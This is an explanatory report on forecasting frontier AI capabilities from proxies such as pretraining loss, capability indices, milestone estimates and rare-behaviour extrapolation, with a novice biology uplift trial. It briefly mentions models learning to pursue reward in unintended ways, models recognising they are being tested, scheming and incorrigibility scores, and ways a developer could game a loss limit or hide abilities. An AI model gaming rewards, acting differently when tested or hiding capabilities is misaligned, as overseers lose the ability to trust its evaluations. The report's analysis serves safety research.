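Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic's losses are far lower than OpenAI's, from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. This does not mean that Claude predicts text three times as well. As Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports, each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Units alone could produce a gap of this size. If a token averaged 3.2 characters, Astra's 0.761 per token would be 0.238 per character, almost the same as Fable 5.2's figure. (This is only arithmetic, since Anthropic may use some other unit.)

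Percentage changes are a little safer to compare, because they stay the same if a company multiplies all its losses by a constant. Over nearly the same two and a half years, OpenAI's loss fell by 16% from GPT-4o to Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 15% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. This comparison assumes that both test texts leave similar room for improvement. If one text contains more that no model could predict, such as arbitrary names in code, its loss would fall by a smaller percentage for the same progress.

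The shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves differ more than their total declines. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Between Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and an unreleased model in November, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, a rate of 0.043 a year. Anthropic's rate of decline thus more than doubled, while OpenAI's increased sevenfold. The acceleration was smaller among Anthropic's released models alone.

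### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan's main evidence is a comparison of these losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The last column of the table gives Epoch AI's public scores as a check on Anthropic's numbers. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
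|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 | 162.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by up to 22 points on the capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Epoch's figures show the same pattern with slightly smaller gaps, so the pattern does not depend on Anthropic's version of the index.

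The reasoning models o1 and o3 get most of their advantage from RL. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as letting the model use it. If, for example, RL raises a base model's success rate on a problem from 5% to 80%, the index goes up, but the pretraining loss stays the same because developers measured it before the RL began.

The two indices' scores for Fable 5 differ by more than 7 points, which is over half a year of progress at Epoch's frontier rate of 14 points a year. Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, which may explain part of the gap. This difference in testing also makes Anthropic's index an unreliable basis for comparing the two companies' latest models.

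A simple backtest shows how much these differences can affect a forecast. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, and its loss was 0.028 lower. A straight line through these two models predicts a score of 128 at o3's loss, which is 21 points too low. At Astra's much lower loss, it predicts 178, close to Astra's actual score of 176.4. The close match is mostly luck, because lowering GPT-4.5's score by 2 points, which is within Epoch's margin of error, lowers the prediction for Astra by 10 points. The line also comes from two models without reasoning training, so it cannot account for what RL added to Astra.

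The relation between loss and capability also changed over time. According to 机器之心, METR noted that progress on Epoch's index, the ECI, had not sped up as much as the decline in OpenAI's loss. If the ECI rose by 14 points a year throughout, a 0.01 drop in loss corresponded to about 6.4 points of progress before February 2026 and 0.9 points afterwards. A forecaster who knew the future loss exactly but used the old conversion would have expected 74 points of progress between February and November, twice the gap between GPT-4 and Fable 5.

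### The case for loss

Loss did much better among Anthropic's 2026 models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Ranking the models by loss puts only one neighbouring pair out of order, and the rank correlation between lower loss and higher capability is 0.96. But the capability gain for a given fall in loss varies. Each 0.001 fall in loss went with about 2.4 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, and about 0.3 from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2. Rounding accounts for some of this, since a reported fall of 0.002 could be anything from 0.001 to 0.003. Loss probably ranks these models well because their base models differ substantially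 and their later training is more alike. From GPT-4o to o3, by contrast, the later training changed enormously while the base model hardly changed.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Faisal quotes him as saying that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A very low loss is therefore good evidence that a developer can build a capable model, but a higher loss is weak evidence that it can't. A lower bound is still useful for early warning, especially if it is available months before anyone can benchmark the finished model.

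Loss also looks like a better proxy for capability than training compute, the usual input to public forecasts. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, and often much less. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which have made total training compute a much poorer guide to capability than loss. A forecaster who tracked only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOPs, a threshold in California's and New York's definitions of a frontier model, would have missed some of the year's strongest models.

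### How much capability grows at a fixed loss

If RL improves models while the loss stands still, a forecaster who uses loss needs to know how quickly this happens. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the rate from 19 reasoning models whose base models are public. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026, and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The estimate uses a regression of the form

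ECI = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)

where c is the yearly gain at a fixed perplexity. Ivanov adjusted the perplexities for differences between tokenizers. The fit has an R² of 0.90 and gives c = 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The frontier of open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year. Dividing one by the other gives 52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

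The percentage depends on which frontier estimate is used as the denominator. Ivanov quotes 16.6 points a year as Epoch's estimate for all models, while Epoch's page gives 14 for reasoning models. Using these would give 42% or 49%, both within the interval. The choice of text mattered even less. Ivanov measured perplexity on collections of web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training cutoffs, and the main result barely changed. This weakens the objection that OpenAI's use of code distorts its curve. It also contrasts with the reversals that Lourie and colleagues found, perhaps because their small models had trained on much narrower collections of text. However, perplexities on single datasets agreed less well than those on the mixtures, and OpenAI used a single source.

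Ivanov doubts whether the 52% applies to closed models. A rough test is to take pairs of closed models with nearly equal published losses and calculate how fast Epoch's index rose between them. The table gives the gains in index points. For GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, it relies on Mowshowitz's reading that their losses are similar.

| Pair | Time between them | Gain in index | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
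| GPT-4o to o3 | 11 months | 18.3 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | 8 months | 11.8 | 17 |
| o1 to o3 | 4 months | 4.4 | 13 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5 | 14 months | 21.0 | 18 |

All four rates are well above Ivanov's 6.9. In these pairs, capability grew about as fast as the whole frontier, or faster, and lower loss contributed almost nothing. Three of the pairs include the move from ordinary models to reasoning models, which companies can make only once. The o1 to o3 pair does not, but it covers only four months, and its gain could be from about 2 to 8 points.

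Lower loss mattered more among Anthropic's latest models. On Anthropic's index, Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher than the unreleased August model at nearly the same loss. The unreleased November model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, with a clearly lower loss. No single percentage seems to describe how much of closed models' progress happens at a fixed loss. Nearly all of it does while a company's base model stays similar in quality, but the share shrinks when the loss falls quickly. Ivanov's 52% is best read as an average over one period of open-weight development.

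### When the proxy becomes a limit

If the 52% did carry over, a limit on perplexity would roughly halve the speed of progress. A gain of 10 points would take 17 months at 6.9 points a year, instead of 9 months at 13.3 points a year. The interval of 35% to 75% gives a range of 12 to 26 months. Ivanov describes halving as the most that a limit could achieve, but 26 months would be a larger slowdown.

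This calculation assumes that companies would otherwise carry on as before, but they would have good reason not to. They could move money and researchers from pretraining to RL, which would speed up progress at a fixed loss. Alternatively, RL might run out of easy gains without better base models, which would slow progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it plausible that current base models are already good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on perplexity would lose most of its effect once RL had produced one. There is no historical data on this because no company has yet developed models under such a limit.

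A limit on how low a model's loss can go would also change which models companies build. Until now, companies have reduced loss because it helps them make better models. Under a limit, they would look for the most capable model whose loss stays above it. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's test would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, although o3 was more capable. A relation between loss and capability fitted to models from before the limit would therefore underestimate the capability of models built under it.

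They could also make the loss look worse without making the finished model less capable. Both Ivanov and Larsen et al. give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but smaller distortions could be enough. If a company trained a base model to give one token in every 500 a probability of one in a million instead of near certainty, each such token would have a loss of 13.8. That would add 0.028 to the average, which is close to the 0.029 gap between Astra and OpenAI's unreleased November model.

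Kaplan argues that a company could distort its loss curve without meaning to. It might change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, switch to a method that does not predict the next token, or let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. Any of these could raise the measured loss without harming the model that comes out of RL. Customers never see pretraining loss, so letting it get worse would hardly hurt the company. A company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

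This is a strong reason to prefer an index when setting a limit, though the 7-point disagreement over Fable 5 shows that an index also leaves room for choice. A company that wanted a lower score could test its models in a weaker set-up and still sell the same product.

Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and possibly to briefly train a suspect model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They admit that it may be unclear what counts as gaming when a company has ordinary reasons for changing its tokenizer or objective. They still support a limit because they think auditors would probably catch the worst cases and developers could improve the standard over time.

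Kaplan's remaining objection, on safety grounds, is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to apply heavier RL to smaller base models. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores in unintended ways. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models that went through later training together, the larger ones behaved better, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI's concern about models' unwritten reasoning is a reason to worry about stronger base models instead, although Kaplan expects the models that monitor them to improve as well.

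Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index measured after reinforcement learning, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models.

A limit would also make forecasting harder, because companies could keep finding better pretraining methods without using them in a full training run. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and warn that a company could catch up very quickly if the limit ended or if it chose to break it. The published loss would have been flat while the limit held, so a forecaster who extrapolated it would miss the jump.

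## Forecasting dangerous capabilities from proxy scores

Loss and capability indices measure a model's general ability, but a safety decision usually depends on a specific one, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a weapon. These specific abilities are hard to forecast directly because models may fail every attempt at a realistic test until they are close to being dangerous, and few such tests exist because experts have to build each one. Nobody can run the most important test, because it would mean causing the harm. *Declare and Justify* (2024) explains that developers design proxy tasks instead, and that they can only infer what future models will do from existing models.

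### Milestones and expert help

If a model succeeds on one attempt in 1,000, testers who run it 300 times have a 74% chance of seeing no successes. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) introduced two ways to estimate such low rates. They tested Google's Gemini models on abilities including cybersecurity and self-proliferation, which covers acquiring resources and setting up infrastructure without human help.

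The milestone method divides a task into steps that the model must complete in order. Testers start the model at each step, with the earlier steps already complete, and multiply the success rates:

P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1 complete) × … × P(step n | steps 1 to n − 1 complete)

Suppose a task has three steps and the model succeeds at each 10% of the time, so it completes the whole task 0.1% of the time. With 100 attempts at each step, testers would see about ten successes per step. Multiplying the three observed success rates would give them an estimate of the whole-task rate that is typically off by about half. If they instead made 300 attempts at the whole task, they would most likely see no successes.

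The other method measures how much help the model needs. At each point the model proposes several continuations, and an expert reads them from most to least probable and picks the first that makes progress. Picking the i-th continuation counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. The estimated chance that the model would have succeeded alone is the product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all the choices. If the expert picks the first continuation twice and then the third, the help totals 5.6 bits and the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or about 2%.

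Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, 2024) checked both methods on ten harmless tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo could sometimes solve, so they could measure the true success rates with 100 complete attempts. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | Steps | Milestone estimate | Expert-help estimate | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
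| Follow puzzles through a series of files | 5 | 39% | 0.4% | 79% |
| Calculate volumes of a gas | 2 | 56% | 0.2% | 91% |
| Write and reuse a mathematical script | 3 | 67% | 14% | 76% |
| Modify a program twice | 2 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 8 | 95% | 0.4% | 96% |

The milestone method worked well when a success required the model to submit every intermediate answer correctly and in order, as well as the final answer. Nine of the ten measured rates then fell inside its intervals. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten were above the interval. Two were above it by less than two percentage points, which chance could explain, but the gaps on the first two tasks in the table are far too large for that. The models were reaching correct answers by routes that the list of steps left out.

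The expert-help estimates were much worse. Even a first choice counts as one bit, so eight first choices in a row give an estimated success rate of 1/256, or 0.4%. The doubling task got this estimate even though the model almost always solved it. Adding a trivial step, such as printing a greeting at the end, adds a bit without making the task harder. Højmark and colleagues conclude that no formula can convert bits into success rates for tasks in general. Falling bits on one fixed task might still show a trend, but a forecaster would need another way to decide how few bits indicate danger.

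The milestone error's varying size is a bigger problem for forecasting than its direction. The measured rate was about 30 times the estimate on the program task (though it rests on three successes), twice the estimate on the file task and almost equal to it on the doubling task, so no single correction would work for all three. Stronger models may also find more ways around a fixed list of steps. In that case the underestimate would grow as models improved, and a trend in milestone scores would rise too slowly.

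Scores for separate steps can also be too optimistic. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 354 mathematics problems. Each model solved every intermediate step separately in at least one of eight attempts, but never the whole problem, on 33–48% of the problems, even when it was given the steps and their answers. Removing likely grading errors reduced the range to 24–37%. The researchers had selected problems on which a small model showed this pattern, so these percentages do not apply to mathematics in general. They also did not separately test the final step, which combines the results. A milestone estimate that multiplies the success rates of separate steps but omits this one can overstate the chance of completing the whole task.

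### One attempt or many

A low success rate per attempt does not rule out danger if someone can try many times. In the 2024 tests, two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four steps in one of the self-proliferation tasks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses these results to calculate how many attempts a model could make while its chance of completing the task stays below 1%, with 97.5% confidence, counting each try at a single step as an attempt. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the start, but only 10 if the model keeps the steps it has completed.

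When the success rate p at each of k steps is low and the number of attempts B is large, the chance of completing the task is roughly

B × p^k if a failure erases all progress, and (B × p)^k ÷ k! if it erases none,

provided the result is small. With four steps, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second. A forecaster who extrapolates p therefore needs a different danger threshold for each case. The calculation also assumes that a model never does better in real use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests do not check this, and a model that learns from its failures would break the assumption.

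### Reference solutions and very large samples

A forecaster can avoid dividing a task into steps by using the log-likelihood that a model assigns to an expert's solution. This score covers only one wording of one solution, so its probability is a lower bound on the model's chance of success. If a solution has 300 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole solution has a probability of about 2 in 10¹⁴. The same model might still solve the task regularly with solutions that are worded differently.

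Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, counted every correct answer instead. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until r of them are correct. If that takes K samples, the score is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after 100,000 samples, so they could detect success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero. They then fitted

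success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. This is the curve that Krajewski and colleagues later fitted to benchmark accuracy, with model size in place of compute.

The researchers trained two series of models and used those with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the results of a model with 2.4 billion. They fitted the curve both to the average success rate and to each question separately. For questions that the small models almost never solved, the per-question fits also used the loss on a reference solution.

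| Test | Measured | Forecast from averages | Forecast from separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Understanding dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05% comes from the first row. On the film test, the forecast from separate questions was 19% too high. All these forecasts extrapolate only a short way, since the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times as much compute.

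The score r/K is too high on average, which this comparison would not reveal. When r is 1, a lucky early success gives a score far above the true rate, but an unlucky run cannot give one equally far below it. For a true rate of 0.1%, the average score is about 0.7% when r is 1 and still about 0.2% when r is 2. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1), with r at least 2, removes this bias. Because the researchers scored the small and large models in the same way, the forecasts could match the results even if both were too high.

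The results on a different set of tests are more worrying for early warning. Eight tasks required models to pick up unusual patterns from a few examples. On five of them, success rates rose faster than the fitted law predicts, so a forecaster who extended the law from the smaller models would have expected success later than it came. On the other three, the smallest models scored zero even after 100,000 samples. Sampling on this scale also requires cheap attempts and automatic checking. If each attempt at an agent task cost $1, 100,000 attempts at that task would cost $100,000.

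### Rare behaviour among many queries

A model can also become more dangerous in practice because more people use it. Developers might test a few thousand queries, while users send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore keeps the model fixed and extrapolates over the number of queries.

Their proxy is the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. Most queries have a tiny elicitation probability, and much of the risk comes from the few with the largest. The forecast concentrates on this upper tail:

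1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between ψ and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to the share 1/n to forecast the worst of n queries, and convert the score back to a probability.

This amounts to assuming that −ln p for the worst query falls as a power of the number of queries. Suppose −ln p is 12 for the worst in 100 queries and 9 for the worst in 1,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.0006% and 0.012%. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by 0.75, so the forecast is 6.75 for the worst in 10,000 and 5.06 for the worst in 100,000. A value of 5.06 corresponds to a probability of 0.6%, about 50 times that of the worst query in 1,000.

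Jones and colleagues compared this method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries (a log-normal fit). They tested both methods on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and separately on whether system prompts would lead a model to choose answers such as seeking power. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10.

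| Quantity forecast | Upper-tail fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answers: share of system prompts that cause them | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, so even the better method was often imprecise. Its forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time, so some of the rest must have been very far off. But it was much less likely to underestimate the worst query's probability, doing so in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Both methods used the same proxy and test queries. The log-normal fit did worse because the many ordinary queries determined its curve, while the forecast was about the extreme ones.

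The experiments extended forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude and drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. The fitted line does not account for this, so a developer would need new test queries whenever the attacks changed.

### Separate trends for separate risks

Combining several risks into one score can hide the one that matters. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models on three text collections, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs for each, and measured the average probability that the models gave to risky answers in 154 sets of questions. With more compute, answers related to self-improvement, influence and self-replication became more likely. Answers related to scheming and incorrigibility (resisting correction) changed little in probability or became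 less likely. For models trained on one collection of web text, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the probability of incorrigible answers by 0.29 percentage points and of scheming answers by 0.06.

All the probabilities stayed between about 49% and 53%, though, and the size of the trends varied with the training text. These small models also had none of the later training that shapes how a chatbot answers. Agreeing with a statement about self-replication is very different from being able to self-replicate, and the results don't show what probability would be dangerous. They are evidence that different risk scores can move in different directions as models grow, but they are a poor basis for predicting when any particular danger will arise.

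*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes measuring each risk separately for a related reason. It defines the alignment burden as the effort needed to keep a risk at a fixed safe level, and assumes this effort grows as a power of the model's capability. If the exponent is below 1, scaling helps because the effort grows more slowly than capability. In the paper's toy example, a fit to the observed model sizes gives an exponent of 0.91, but the fastest-growing risk has an exponent of 1.15, and the effort it requires eventually uses up all the capacity for safety work.

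### From a high score to harm

We could forecast a model's test score perfectly and still not know how much harm the model could help someone do. The best public evidence on this comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represent part of the process of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers chose these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks and used versions without safety classifiers.

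In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Other measures from the same trial looked better for AI:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Evidence for a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | None |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | Borderline (P = 0.059) |
| Higher completion at each of 22 steps | 21 steps | 1 step | 81–96% probability of a benefit, depending on the task |

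A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could have reported either no benefit or a fairly consistent one. Hong and colleagues had preregistered completion of the core tasks as the main outcome, so they reported it first and treated the step-by-step analysis as exploratory. The step-by-step measure is more sensitive because most people failed the full sequence, but reaching a later step matters for safety only if it makes eventual success more likely.

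Computer-based tests gave a much clearer result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by about four and raised their accuracy from around 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work also requires manual skill and noticing when something has gone wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and heavier use of AI did not predict success at cell culture. In mid-2025, therefore, access to models with high benchmark scores did not give novices a large, reliable advantage in the laboratory.

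The trial does not rule out that the models helped. So few people finished the core tasks that the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, and both predictions were too high. The researchers had chosen the trial's size based on similarly high expectations.

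The trial is also a single measurement of models now well over a year old, used by people with four hours of training on them. The researchers warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. A forecaster could use it to relate benchmark scores to laboratory results at one point, but would need a comparable trial with newer models to estimate how fast real assistance is growing. Better models could close the gap quickly if the main obstacle was model errors, but slowly if it was the users' manual skill.

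### How safety frameworks use scores

Company safety frameworks usually define a danger threshold by what a model could help someone do, which they then have to connect to something measurable. General scores such as compute, loss or a capability index are most useful for deciding when to examine a model more closely. OpenAI's proposed limits on loss would go further and make a general score a reason to stop.

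*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes three kinds of test that can inform such decisions. Relative assessments depend on well-chosen benchmarks and standard conditions. Bottleneck assessments test the abilities that experts consider most relevant to a threat. Threat simulations imitate a realistic scenario and need enough data to detect a meaningful effect. Relative assessments can give a forecaster results for dozens of models, while a simulation as elaborate as the laboratory trial may provide one result every year or two. The tests that most closely resemble the real threat therefore tend to provide the least data for fitting a trend.

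Someone still has to decide which score corresponds to the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a company whose threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is "material uplift" beyond what existing tools such as internet search provide. The assessment gave the company 11% for risk modelling because its framework did not set out the steps from uplift to harm. Without those steps, it is hard to say whether a benchmark score of 60% or 90% should count as material uplift, so it is unclear what should follow from a forecast of when models will reach either score.

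### One decision with three dates

Suppose a developer wants safeguards in place by the time its models can complete a dangerous task 20% of the time. It has estimated a threshold for each of three proxies from harmless tasks of similar difficulty, and it extends each proxy's trend in a straight line. The numbers are invented.

| Proxy | A year ago | Today | Threshold | Forecast crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
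| Loss per token on an expert's solution | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 6 months |
| Milestone estimate, extended in log-odds | 1.1% | 5% | 20% | 12 months |
| General capability index | 100 | 110 | 130 | 24 months |

Each of these choices is reasonable, and, as with the four straight lines fitted to the same models earlier, the developer could not tell from the fits alone which forecast was wrong. Suppose that each month of safeguards before the danger arrives causes 1 unit of harm, because they block legitimate users, and each month of danger without safeguards causes 10 units. The developer considers the three dates equally likely.

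| Safeguards start in | Cost if danger arrives in month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 0 | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| Month 12 | 60 | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| Month 24 | 180 | 120 | 0 | 100 |

Acting on the earliest of the three forecast dates gives the lowest average loss. Acting on their average, month 14, gives an average loss of about 37 because it is too late for two of the three dates.

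The developer could instead use the early forecasts as a reason to test. Suppose a thorough test costs 2 units and the developer tests in months 6 and 12. It introduces safeguards as soon as a test finds the danger, or in month 24 if neither test does. If the tests never miss a danger that is present, the average cost falls to about 3. If each test has a 20% chance of missing it, the average cost rises to about 17, which is worse than introducing safeguards in month 6 without testing. Missed dangers are a realistic concern because the milestone method often gave estimates well below what the models could do.

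### What to fix, report and backtest

A forecaster who chooses the proxy after seeing the dates could justify waiting 6 months or 24, so the forecaster should fix the proxies and curves before testing the new model. For a dangerous capability, the forecaster should also record:

- The target, including the tools available, the number of attempts and whether a failed attempt loses its progress.
- The threshold for each proxy and the exact prompts. Held and colleagues found that changing only the format of the MMLU questions changed the share of variation in the loss that compute explained from 28% to 68%.
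- The action that will follow from each result, and the assumed costs of acting early and late.

The forecaster should then report the date forecast from every proxy, along with the number of attempts and successes, since a success rate of zero is much weaker evidence after ten attempts than after 1,000.

Backtests can use harmless tasks with a similar structure. For each proxy, the forecaster records how many months too early or too late the predicted date for models reaching 20% was. The backtest should use the same time horizon as the real forecast and include tasks that models still can't do. A sample of only tasks that models have since learned would leave out the cases where progress was slower than expected, making proxies that tend to give early dates look more accurate than they are.

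### The problem of false alarms

Always acting on the earliest forecast date leads to false alarms, because someone can nearly always find a proxy that gives an alarming date. Suppose every proxy is right on average, with independent errors of typically 6 months. The earliest of three forecasts will be about 5 months too early on average. Patel and colleagues compared 80 proxies, and the earliest of 80 forecasts will be about 15 months too early on average. Repeated false alarms waste resources, and people may stop responding to them.

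The costs suggest a better rule. Let F be the probability that the danger will have arrived by a given month. Delaying safeguards for that month saves 1 unit with probability 1 − F and costs 10 units with probability F, so the developer should stop delaying once

10 × F = 1 × (1 − F), or F = 1/11, about 9%.

If backtests show that the proxy with the earliest date is usually wrong, the developer might give the three dates probabilities of 5%, 60% and 35%. The average loss would be 9.9 units if safeguards started in month 6 and 7.2 if they started in month 12, so the developer should wait for the second date. If each month of missed danger added 100 units of loss instead of 10, the limit would be about 1%, and the developer should start them in month 6.

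The rule can also require action before any of the forecast dates. The three proxies use many of the same models, so their forecast dates could all be too late, as the fitted law's were on five of the eight pattern tasks. If the true date came before the earliest forecast in more than one in eleven comparable backtests, the developer in this example should have safeguards ready before month 6.
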